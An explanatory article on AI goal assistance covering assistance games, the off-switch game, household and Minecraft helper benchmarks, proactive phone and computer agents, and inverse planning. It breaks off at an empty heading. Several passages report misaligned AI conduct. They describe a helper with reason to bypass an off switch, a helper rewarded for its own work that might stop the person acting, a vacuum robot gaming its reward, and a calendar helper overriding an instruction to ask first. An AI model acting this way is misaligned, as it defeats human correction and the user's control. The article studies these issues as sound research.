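# Inferring a person's goal and helping with it: planners and learned policies for AI assistance

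## What does it mean to help with a goal that has not been stated?

Goal assistance is the problem of building an AI system that helps a person reach a goal they have not stated. The system, or helper, uses what the person does and anything they say to estimate what they want, then picks actions that should achieve it sooner. Researchers in robotics, planning and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) have worked on the problem, mostly in simulated homes and games, where they can run the same task with and without help.

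Suppose a person walks into a kitchen where a helper stands idle. The person wants to set the kitchen table for two, set the coffee table for two, or gather snacks, and the helper does not know which. The person takes two forks out of a cabinet. Snacks now seem unlikely, but the forks fit both tables equally well. The helper could fetch two plates and put them on the kitchen table, which saves time if the guess is right and makes extra work if it is wrong. Or it could hand the plates to the person, which helps a little less than a correct placement but is useful for either table. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduces its household helper with a scene much like this one, and its helper hands over the plates.

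### Goals, beliefs and plans

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment: where every plate, fork and person is, and which cabinets are open. An *action*, such as walking to the cabinet or grabbing a fork, changes the state. A *goal* is a set of conditions that the final state must meet. Each condition is a *goal predicate* and comes with a count. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch-And-Help*, an earlier household challenge, give the example of two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, where any two plates will do. The kitchen scene has three possible goals:

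| Goal | Goal predicates |
|---|---|
| Set the kitchen table | 2 plates, 2 forks and 2 water glasses on the kitchen table |
| Set the coffee table | 2 plates, 2 forks and 2 water glasses on the coffee table |
| Gather snacks | 1 remote control, 1 condiment and 1 bag of chips on the coffee table |

*NOPA* has many more than three possible goals. Table setting alone has 12 (one to three people, water or wine glasses, two tables), and the five kinds of household task together have 661. A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition that the helper can bring about on the way to a goal, such as the plates being in the person's hands.

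The helper's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. Suppose each of the three goals starts at one third, and that a person setting either table would go for the forks at this point half the time, while a person gathering snacks would do so one time in fifty. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the chance of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. After the person goes for the forks, each table has a probability of 0.49 and snacks 0.02. If the person then heads for the kitchen table, a move nine times likelier under that goal than under either of the others, the probability of the kitchen table rises to about 0.90. These numbers are invented, and *goal inference* is the task of getting realistic ones.

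Once the helper has a goal, or a belief over several, it needs a way to choose actions. A *planner* searches for them by trying out sequences of actions in a model of the world and returning one that reaches the goal. There are usually far too many sequences to try them all, so *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) simulates many of them, records how well each first action turned out, and spends most of the later simulations on the promising ones. A *policy* is a function that takes in the situation and returns an action. If it also takes in a goal, it is a *goal-conditioned policy*. Designers often train policies by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a program acts by trial and error and adjusts itself towards the actions that earn more reward. A trained policy chooses actions quickly because most of the computation was done during training. A planner has to search at every step, but it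 can handle a new goal without retraining.

### Two parts, or one policy

Most household helpers have two parts. In *Watch-And-Help*, a goal inference model watches a simulated person (a program playing the person's part) complete a task once, and outputs a set of goal predicates. That set goes to a planner, to a learned policy or to a mixture of the two, which then picks the helper's actions in a different apartment. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, write the two-part design as a single formula. With the goal *g* as the only hidden quantity, it reads:

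$$P(a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{g} P(a \mid s, g)\; P(g \mid \text{history})$$

The right-hand factor is goal inference. The left-hand factor is a planner or goal-conditioned policy that recommends an action in the current state *s*, assuming *g* is the goal. The sum weights each goal's recommended action by the goal's probability.

Taken literally, the formula leaves out useful actions such as handing over the plates. A helper that knew which table to set would put the plates there directly, so handing them over is not the best action for either goal, and a weighted mixture of the best actions for each goal would never include it. The helper has to score every candidate action against all the goals at once. Suppose a correct placement saves ten steps, a wrong one adds ten, and a handover saves six for either table. If each table has a probability of 0.49, putting the plates on the kitchen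 table saves about zero steps on average, while handing them over saves nearly six. If the kitchen table has a probability of 0.90, putting the plates there saves eight steps on average and is the better choice. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) apply this principle in their helper, CLIPS, which picks the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals it still considers possible. For household tasks, Zhang and colleagues also pass their inferred goals to the uncertainty-aware planner from *NOPA* instead of sampling from the mixture.

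The alternative is to train one policy on the whole history of states and actions, without requiring it to output an explicit goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AssistanceZero*, using a standard RL algorithm in a version of the building game Minecraft. The algorithm learned to build houses when it was given the plan, but it struggled to help a simulated person whose plan was hidden. They attribute this to the policy having to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Their own system separates the two tasks.

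### The assistance game

Both designs are attempts at the same formal problem, the *assistance game*. It has two players, a person H and a helper R, who act in the same world. Its ingredients are:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters* θ, which encode what the person wants;
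- a reward function R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) that scores each step;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance picks a θ and only the person sees it. In the kitchen, θ is one of the three rows of the table, and the reward might be a bonus once every predicate holds, minus a small cost for each step. Both players receive the same reward. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the helper's can depend only on what has happened so far. A pair of policies is as good as its expected total reward. With *r*<sub>t</sub> for the reward both players receive at step *t*, *T* for the last step, and 𝔼 for the average over goals and chance events, that is:

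$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right]$$

The helper has reason to infer the goal, and the person has reason to make it clear, because both behaviours raise the shared reward. The formula does not require either behaviour explicitly.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe an early version of this problem, which they call a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. Their examples include a cook who might be making any of several dishes and a computer user looking for a folder. The model includes a fixed table of how likely the person is to take each action, given the state and the goal. The person's actions need not be optimal. The helper's policy has to use the whole history, because any earlier action may be evidence about the goal.

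*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats both the person and the robot as players in a game. It builds on an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a person's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that they act as if alone. The paper shows that acting as if alone is often a mistake. In its example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Acting as if alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but they signal that they value the two kinds almost equally, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Fern and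 colleagues' model leaves out this kind of signalling because the person in it does not choose a strategy.

### One decision-maker, and still too hard

A game between two adaptive players is hard to solve, so most helper designers fix one of them. They write or train a *human model*, a program that gives the probability of each of the person's actions for any state and goal. They then look for the helper policy that does best with that model. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this turns the game into a single-agent *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. Once the human model is fixed, the person's next move has a known probability for each state and goal, so the person can be treated as part of the helper's environment. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the person's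 actions give the helper information about it. Fern and colleagues describe the result as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, where the helper is in one of them but can't see which. In the scene above, these are three kitchens that look the same but differ in how the person moves and which arrangements count as finished.

In a POMDP of this kind, the current state and the belief over θ together contain everything in the history that bears on the best action. This formally justifies the two-part design, because a goal inference module can pass on its full belief without losing anything relevant to the choice of action. Passing on only the likeliest goal can lose a great deal, as in the plates example. The guarantee also depends on the human model being right, and a real person who changes tactics on noticing the helper no longer behaves as the model assumes.

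Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had given a different reduction to a POMDP that leaves the person free to strategise. At each step, an imaginary coordinator chooses an action for the helper and a rule telling the person what to do under every possible θ. The coordinator has |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> · |A<sup>R</sup>| choices per step. If the person and the helper have ten actions each, that is 10,000 choices for the three kitchen goals and ten trillion for the 12 table-setting goals from *NOPA*. Exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so this approach works only for very small problems, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out.

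Assuming the person's behavior follows a fixed pattern removes that explosion, but planning is still hard because a complete plan must specify what the helper will do after every possible sequence of the person's actions. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves them all in reasonable time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a helping task in which each clause of a formula is a possible goal. The person sets half of the true-or-false variables by coin flip, and the helper sets the others. The reward comes only if the clause chosen as the hidden goal is true, so a helper that can guarantee the reward has solved the puzzle.

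Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late. A person who fetches forks reveals more. For a restricted class of problems, in which the person is competent alone and help never does harm, they showed that a simple short-sighted rule loses little compared with an *oracle helper*, which knows the goal. The loss is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty about the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and a helper who interact repeatedly, and gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that setting. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger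 share is computationally intractable.

The larger test environments are too big to solve exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so a helper cannot list a probability for each one. The basic model assumes that both players see the whole physical world. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, drops that assumption.

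### Why alignment researchers care

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In one of the paper's examples, a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, the machine has a single fixed objective, to maximise the person's own reward, but is uncertain what that reward is. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher recalls an earlier, naive plan to recover human values from a huge record of behaviour and then train an AI to maximise them. People saw many problems with that plan, and the assistance game was meant to address some of them.

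A helper that is uncertain of its objective has a reason to watch before acting, and also to let itself be stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows the second point with a very small model. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot plans to clear papers off the kitchen table to make room for plates, and thinks this is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and decides rationally, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one. Waiting is strictly best whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad and the person decides rationally.

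Both conditions matter. If the person in this example decided by coin flip, waiting would be worth only 1 and the helper would do better to go ahead. A helper certain that its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it has a reason to bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and even want it in some cases. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the safety argument then depends on how accurate the helper's uncertainty is, and a helper that grows confident in the wrong goal loses its reason to defer when deferring would help most.

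In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) construct a case in which a robot helps with the wrong goal within a few moves. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. If the goal is an L, the next block can go on top or at the side. If it is the other shape, the block must go at the side. The person wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone reasons that someone building an L would have done the same half the time. If it began with probability *b* on the other shape, it now assigns that shape probability 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot completes the L, and no move open to the person could have prevented this.

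Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose moves that reveal their goal. Someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, which would have made that goal clear, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the other shape. They prove that, in games where actions separate the goals this cleanly, one round of this reasoning gives an exact solution to the whole game. Other alignment researchers had doubted this approach because it relies on the person intending to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to the person whether or not that assumption holds. That is true, but a person who wants the L and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will now get the wrong shape.

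## How is it measured whether a helper helped?

In a simulator, researchers can run a task twice from the same starting position, once with the person alone and once with a helper, and compare the number of steps. Most of the evidence on goal assistance comes from comparisons like this. The value of these comparisons depends on the environment, the measure and the controls. A helper can look useful on one measure while doing harm on another.

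### The test environments

Watch-And-Help runs in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments. After watching the simulated person complete a task once, the helper does the same task with them in a different apartment, where the objects are in new places. Puig and colleagues provide 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each, and reserve two of the apartments for testing. Each goal combines two to eight predicates from 30 types, which cover five household activities, such as washing dishes and putting away groceries. In the first test set, each goal belongs to a single activity but combines predicates in a way not seen in training. Goals in the second set mix two activities.

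Each player sees only the room they are in and can't see inside closed cabinets, so searching is much of the work. A player walks one metre per step. The episode ends in success when every predicate holds, or in failure after 250 steps.

Online Watch-And-Help removes this demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working towards it. Puig and colleagues trained their goal inference network for this version on up to 6,000 episodes of a simulated person working alone, and tested helpers on 100 episodes in two new apartments. The limit is again 250 steps, but both players can now see the whole apartment.

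Researchers have also used much smaller worlds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in Doors, Keys and Gems, a grid puzzle in which players use keys to open doors and reach a gem. Laidlaw and colleagues group this puzzle with earlier tests that had about ten possible goals or fewer. In Construction, a grid game that Zhang and colleagues adapted for *MindZero*, a person wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to work out which two.

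Laidlaw and colleagues' own environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Its world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal, which only the person can see, is a house from a collection built by participants in an earlier study. There are more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a reward of 1, and each wrong one earns a reward of −1. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

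### Counting steps, successes and blocks

The standard measure in the household tests is *speedup*:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{steps the person needs alone}}{\text{steps needed with the helper}} - 1$$

If a person takes 60 steps to finish a task alone and 40 with the helper, the speedup is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5. A speedup of 0 means the helper made no difference, 1 means the pair finished in half the time, and a negative number means the helper slowed the person down.

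Speedup can mislead when it is averaged over episodes, as in both household tests. Suppose a person working alone would take 60 steps on each of two tasks. A helper cuts the first to 30 steps, a speedup of 1, and lengthens the second to 120, a speedup of −0.5. The average speedup is 0.25, so the helper looks useful, even though the two tasks took 150 steps in total with the helper and would have taken 120 without it.

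*Success rate* is the share of episodes that reach the goal within the limit. Watch-And-Help also has a *cumulative reward* that combines success with speed. An episode gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.004 for every step. Success at step 50 gives 1 − 50 × 0.004 = 0.8, and success at step 200 gives 0.2. A failed episode runs to the 250-step limit and scores −1. Success just before the limit scores about 0, so a delay of a few steps at that point can lower the score by a full point.

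Puig and colleagues measure goal inference separately from the help itself, using the *F1 score* over goal predicates. If the goal is to put two plates, two forks and two glasses on the kitchen table, and the helper infers two plates, two forks and an apple there, then four of its five guesses are right (a precision of 0.8) and it finds four of the six true items (a recall of 0.67), counting each object separately. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73. For Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues plot F1 throughout the task, because a correct inference is of little use once the person has nearly finished.

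A helper can know enough to be useful even when its F1 score is low. If it predicts every object correctly but wrongly expects them to go on the coffee table, every predicate is wrong and its F1 is 0, but it still knows enough to hand the person the plates.

In Minecraft, players often leave the house unfinished, so Laidlaw and colleagues report how much of it the pair completed, how many blocks the person placed or broke, and what share of the house the helper built. If a person places or breaks 200 blocks alone and 150 with a helper, the helper has saved 50 actions. That is an improvement only if the house is at least as complete as the one built alone, since a person who stops early also saves actions. The helper's share is negative if it sets the building back more than it advances it, and one of the helpers they trained by reinforcement learning scored −14.4%.

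These measures all leave out the person's opinion, so researchers also ask for ratings. In Watch-And-Help, 12 people worked with three helpers over 90 trials. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 7, how much the helper knew about the goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it to do its job. In the Minecraft study, 16 people each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They did one of the other four alone, one with each of two AI helpers, and one with an expert human player. People get faster with repetition, so Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order of these four builds between participants.

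Studies with about a dozen participants can detect large effects but not small ones. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 12 people did household tasks, and the average speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model from Google. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors were above six percentage points, so the study doesn't show that the two are equally good either.

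### What the controls isolate

A helper that produces a speedup of 0.5 might have inferred the goal well, or it might have been a capable worker in a task where almost any extra help would be useful. The household tests separate these explanations by changing one part of the set-up at a time.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Person alone | The starting point for every speedup |
| Helper that takes random actions | The effect of having a second player at all |
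| Helper that pursues a random goal | The effect of skilled action without goal inference |
| Helper that is told the true goal | The cost of errors in goal inference |
| Helper that knows the goal and where everything is | The cost of searching as well |

The random helper in Watch-And-Help did not differ significantly from no helper, though it sometimes sped up the task by happening to open a cabinet, which let the person see what was inside and search less. A skilled helper with a random goal did worse than no helper because it often undid the person's work. A good planner is therefore not enough in this environment, and a positive result for a helper with an inferred goal is evidence that the inference helped.

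An oracle helper, which knows the goal, shows how much speedup is available. In Online Watch-And-Help its average speedup was 1.29, which corresponds to finishing a 100-step task in about 44 steps. The gap between this figure and another helper's score can be attributed to not knowing the goal, as it usually is, only if both helpers choose their actions in the same way. Puig and colleagues' oracle uses an ordinary planner, while the NOPA helper uses a different one that can also hand objects over, so some of the gap between them may come from the planners. The expert human in the Minecraft study couldn't see the target house either, so the expert's results show what a skilled helper can achieve without being told the goal.

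### What a single score misses

Average speedup alone is not enough to judge a helper, because it can be good even when the person fails more often with the helper than alone. On Watch-And-Help's second test set, where goals mix two activities, the best helper had an average speedup of 0.21, but the simulated person reached the goal in only 88.6% of episodes with it, compared with 95.4% alone.

Speedup also doesn't measure what the helper does to the rest of the home. If a helper takes six forks out of a drawer when the person needs four, and leaves the other two on the floor, its speedup doesn't suffer as long as the table is set on time. NOPA's helper puts back objects that turn out to be unnecessary. When Puig and colleagues switched this behaviour off, speedup hardly changed, but the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment, which they counted separately.

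Loss of control is harder to measure. Someone who enjoys decorating a house may not want a helper to finish it, yet every block the helper places raises its share of the building and can reduce the number of actions the person takes. Training a helper on such a measure makes the problem worse. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a helper only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the helper may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. A shared reward removes that incentive, but a block still earns the same reward whoever places it.

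The simulated person can distort a score too. In Watch-And-Help, a helper with the wrong goal might keep moving a wine glass to the dishwasher while the simulated person kept moving it back to the table, until time ran out. Real people noticed the conflict, dealt with the other objects first and came back to the glass later. They succeeded more often with this helper than the simulated person did, so the simulation had exaggerated the harm.

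### Why speedups from different tests don't compare

Zhang and colleagues report speedup as a percentage, and their best helper, MindZero, reaches 19.1% on Online Watch-And-Help. In the original Watch-And-Help tests by Puig and colleagues, the oracle reached 1.29, or 129%. The tests share a name, but their results aren't directly comparable, because Puig and colleagues let both players see the whole apartment, while Zhang and colleagues describe their household setting as partially observable.

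Visibility affects both halves of the speedup formula. When objects are hidden, the person takes longer alone, which leaves more time to save, but the helper also has to search, which makes it slower. Opening cabinets also becomes a way to help, as it did for the random helper, whereas it reveals nothing to a person who can already see inside. The published scores don't show which of these effects is largest, so there is no way to convert a speedup measured with hidden objects into one measured with everything visible.

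Comparisons between environments are weaker still. MindZero's best speedup is 24.5% in Construction and 19.1% in the household tests, but the tasks have little in common, since the first involves bringing two blocks together and the second involves chores such as setting a table for three. A fair comparison gives helpers the same tasks, the same simulated person and the same view of the world. In Zhang and colleagues' household tests, for example, a helper with a random goal scored −2.2% and the untrained version of their best model scored 2.3%. Those scores are much better baselines for the 19.1% than the oracle's score from the earlier test.

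### Recorded work on real computers

The same problem of measuring help arises with helpers on a phone or computer, where there are no plates or blocks to count. These helpers are usually language models that watch what a person does and offer help unprompted. Researchers published several tests of them in 2026.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of more than 500 hours of ordinary computer work by volunteers, most of them students. The recordings include 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them the person was using an AI tool. A model receives the previous five minutes of activity and has to decide whether the person needs help now and, if so, what kind. Its timing counts as correct if the person did turn to an AI tool at that point. The benchmark scores the proposed help on whether it falls into the right category, such as programming or looking up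 information, and on how closely it resembles the person's actual request.

Without extra training, the best model correctly judged when to offer help 64.4% of the time. The published scores imply that about half of the test moments were real requests, so offering help every time would have scored about 50%. Training a small open model on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. One possible reason for the difference is timing. The volunteers in the real recordings used AI tools in bursts with long gaps between them, but a language model that Tang and colleagues asked to imitate this spread its requests much more evenly.

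A recording of a person working without the helper cannot show whether help would have changed the outcome, for example by letting them finish earlier or by distracting them and making them finish later. The person never receives the help, so they do the same thing next whatever the model proposes.

The scoring also treats asking for help as the same as needing it. Suppose a student spends an hour reformatting references by hand and never thinks of asking an AI tool. A helper that offered to do it would be marked wrong, even though the offer may have been very useful. A helper that correctly predicts a request gets full marks for timing even if it would have answered the request badly. Tang and colleagues leave live studies with users to future work.

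### Simulated people who respond

Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, argue that only interaction can test this kind of helper, because what a person does depends on what the helper has done. Their environment, PARE, simulates a phone with nine everyday apps, such as email, a calendar and shopping, and includes 143 tasks. A language model plays the person and has to open an app and move through its screens one at a time, as a phone user would, while the helper can read and change data in every app directly.

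At first the helper can only look and make proposals. If a text from a roommate mentions that the soap has run out, it might propose adding soap to the shopping list. The simulated person can accept, reject or ignore the proposal, and the helper carries it out only if the person accepts. Nathani and colleagues measure how often the goal is reached, how often the helper makes a proposal and how often the simulated person accepts. A helper that makes many bad proposals therefore can't look good just because a few succeed.

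One study tested seven language models as helpers. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each reached the goal about 42% of the time. Claude made a proposal on 12.8% of turns, and the simulated person accepted 78.2% of them. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals and had 70.2% accepted. Claude was unreliable, succeeding at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of tasks but in all four on only 18.2%. These models are now about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

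The results also depend on which model plays the person. Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of the tasks with three different simulated people and got these success rates:

| Helper | Person played by GPT-5-mini | Person played by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Person played by Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
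| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

Nathani and colleagues conclude that the order of the helpers is stable, which is roughly true of how often the simulated person accepts their proposals but not of how often they succeed. Gemini 3 Flash comes third in success with one simulated person and clearly first with another. The main results also lack the most basic control used in the household tests, in which the person works alone. A success rate of 42% therefore doesn't show how many of those goals the simulated person would have reached without help.

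### Help over several days

PARE's tasks last at most ten turns, so they can't show whether a bad experience on Monday makes a person refuse help on Thursday. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym to test this. Each of its ten scenarios lasts seven to ten simulated days and has three versions of the simulated person. One wants to approve every change, one lets the helper prepare plans, and one also delegates specified actions such as a purchase. Fixed rules decide whether the simulated person approves a request, and a language model only phrases the reply.

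In a shopping scenario, the person asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good helper answers, notices that the monitor needs a £10 cable to work with the person's laptop, and checks the next morning whether it is in stock. If the price drops after the purchase, the helper prepares a claim for the difference. All three versions of the person want the helper to ask before submitting that claim.

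Oh and colleagues tested 23 configurations, with 90 runs each, combining nine language models with three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for work quality, 65.1 out of 100. It correctly put urgent work first and postponed the rest in 51.7% of cases, while every other model scored below 20%. It matched the person's wishes about how far to go (preparing something, suggesting it or doing it) in 52.4% of cases. A score for task quality alone would not show how often a helper does too much or too little.

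Two other language models then judged how much the person should trust the helper, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the work, where 1 is a perfect match. Task quality correlated only weakly (0.34) with whether the helper had respected the person's wishes. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.60 for technical competence and 4.72 for being understandable. Oh and colleagues conclude that language-model judges tend to overlook it when a helper oversteps.

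Some link between trust and quality is expected because competence is one of the five aspects of trust that the judges rated. The stronger evidence comes from 30 people who read logs of a helper's week. In one log, a user tells the helper to ask before adding anything to the calendar. On the fourth day, the helper adds a study session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session suits the user's schedule and nothing goes wrong. When a helper went from respecting such wishes to ignoring them, readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the opposite change raised it by only 1.27. The readers were judging someone else's calendar, and they did not rate the same episodes as the language models, so the study can't show exactly how inaccurate the judges are. Still, it gives a reason not to use a language model's trust rating in place of a person's.

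## How can a goal be inferred from a person's actions?

When a person takes two forks out of a cabinet, the helper needs a way to use that action as evidence of the person's goal. One way is to train a neural network to predict the goal directly from behaviour, using recordings labelled with the person's goal. Another is *inverse planning*, in which the helper works out what a person with each possible goal would sensibly do and favours the goals that fit what the person did. Puig and colleagues combine the two in NOPA.

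### A trained recogniser

The goal inference model in Watch-And-Help is a network of the first kind. Its input is a recording of the simulated person completing a task, in the form of a symbolic description of the objects in view at each step. It processes the recording in four stages:

1. A Transformer, a type of network that relates each item in a set to all the others, turns the objects in view at one step into a list of 128 numbers.
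2. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence while keeping a running memory, goes through these lists in order.
3. The model averages the LSTM's outputs over the whole recording.
4. Thirty classifiers, one for each type of goal predicate, each use this average to estimate a count.

If the person set the dinner table for two, the classifier for plates on the dinner table should output 2, and the one for apples in the fridge should output 0. The counts from all 30 classifiers make up the inferred goal. Puig and colleagues trained the network with the true goals as labels, and generated 5,303 extra demonstrations just for this training.

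They also tried giving the model different inputs, with these results on the first test set:

| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every state in the demonstration | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The last state only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The person's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance level | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With every state as input, the recogniser misses few of the true predicates but adds some false ones. With only the last state, it misses a quarter of the true predicates. One likely reason is that the simulated person closes the fridge or dishwasher after using it, which hides the objects inside. The last state also doesn't show whether the plates on the table were there from the start. The person's actions remove nearly all the doubt about the goal, since an action such as putting a plate on the dinner table corresponds almost directly to a predicate.

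These scores are for an easier problem than inferring a goal during live help. The recogniser is given a complete, successful demonstration, so it doesn't have to predict what the person will do next. The test demonstrations also come from the same five apartments as the training ones, because Puig and colleagues used the two reserved apartments only for the helping stage. The network can't output a goal outside its 30 predicates, and its accuracy falls when a goal mixes two activities.

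### Inverse planning

The network does not explicitly represent why someone setting a table would want forks. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) start from that question in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They propose that people understand each other by assuming that others pursue their goals fairly efficiently and reasoning backwards from actions to goals. In their model, each step carries a small penalty until the person reaches the goal. The person tends to choose routes with a low total penalty but sometimes takes a worse one.

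Later papers usually write the model like this:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here *Q*<sub>g</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that starts in state *s* with action *a* and reaches goal *g*. The sum is over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The helper then updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as before.

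The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person prefers more efficient plans. At β = 0 they act at random, so their actions provide no evidence about the goal. As β grows, they become more likely to choose the most efficient plan.

In the kitchen scene, suppose that β is 1, that the three goals start out equally likely, and that the person has just two options at each point. If *d* is the cost of the cheapest plan starting with the observed action, minus the cost of the cheapest plan starting with the alternative, the formula becomes:

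$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta d)}$$

Taking a fork saves two steps over the alternative for someone setting either table, and adds two for someone gathering snacks. The action therefore has a probability of 0.88 under each table goal and 0.12 under snacks. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum, 1.88, gives the helper's new belief. The person then walks to the kitchen table. Compared with the alternative, this saves two steps if they want to set that table, adds two if they want to set the coffee table, and makes no difference if they are gathering snacks.

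| Goal | *d* for taking a fork | Belief afterwards | *d* for walking to the kitchen table | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the kitchen table | −2 | 0.47 | −2 | 0.82 |
| Set the coffee table | −2 | 0.47 | +2 | 0.11 |
| Gather snacks | +2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The costs are invented, but in a real system a planner would compute them, so nobody would have to record how often people fetch forks when setting a table.

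The result depends heavily on β. After the same two actions, the probability that the kitchen table is the goal is 0.48 if β is 0.25 and 0.996 if β is 3. If the person is setting the coffee table and only stopped at the kitchen table to put something down, a helper using β = 3 is almost certain of the wrong goal. A helper using β = 0.25 avoids that mistake but learns very little from someone who acts efficiently.

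Baker and colleagues chose β by fitting the model to people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move around a wall, which sometimes had a gap, towards one of three marked goals. They rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through its gap, people rated the goal the gap led to as less likely. Inverse planning predicts this because the gap would have been a shorter route to that goal.

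A model in which the dot's goal could change on the way correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. The fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 because it had to treat every change of direction as noise, while the changing-goal model fitted best with β = 2. A low β can therefore be a sign that the model of the human is incomplete, rather than a sign that people behave randomly.

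A much simpler rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it most recently moved towards, did nearly as well in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.96. Most of its errors came from trials that Baker and colleagues designed so that the rule and the full calculation would give different answers. The correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about a goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people infer goals by something like the full calculation, but weaker evidence that a helper needs it in simple surroundings.

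### Getting the costs from a planner

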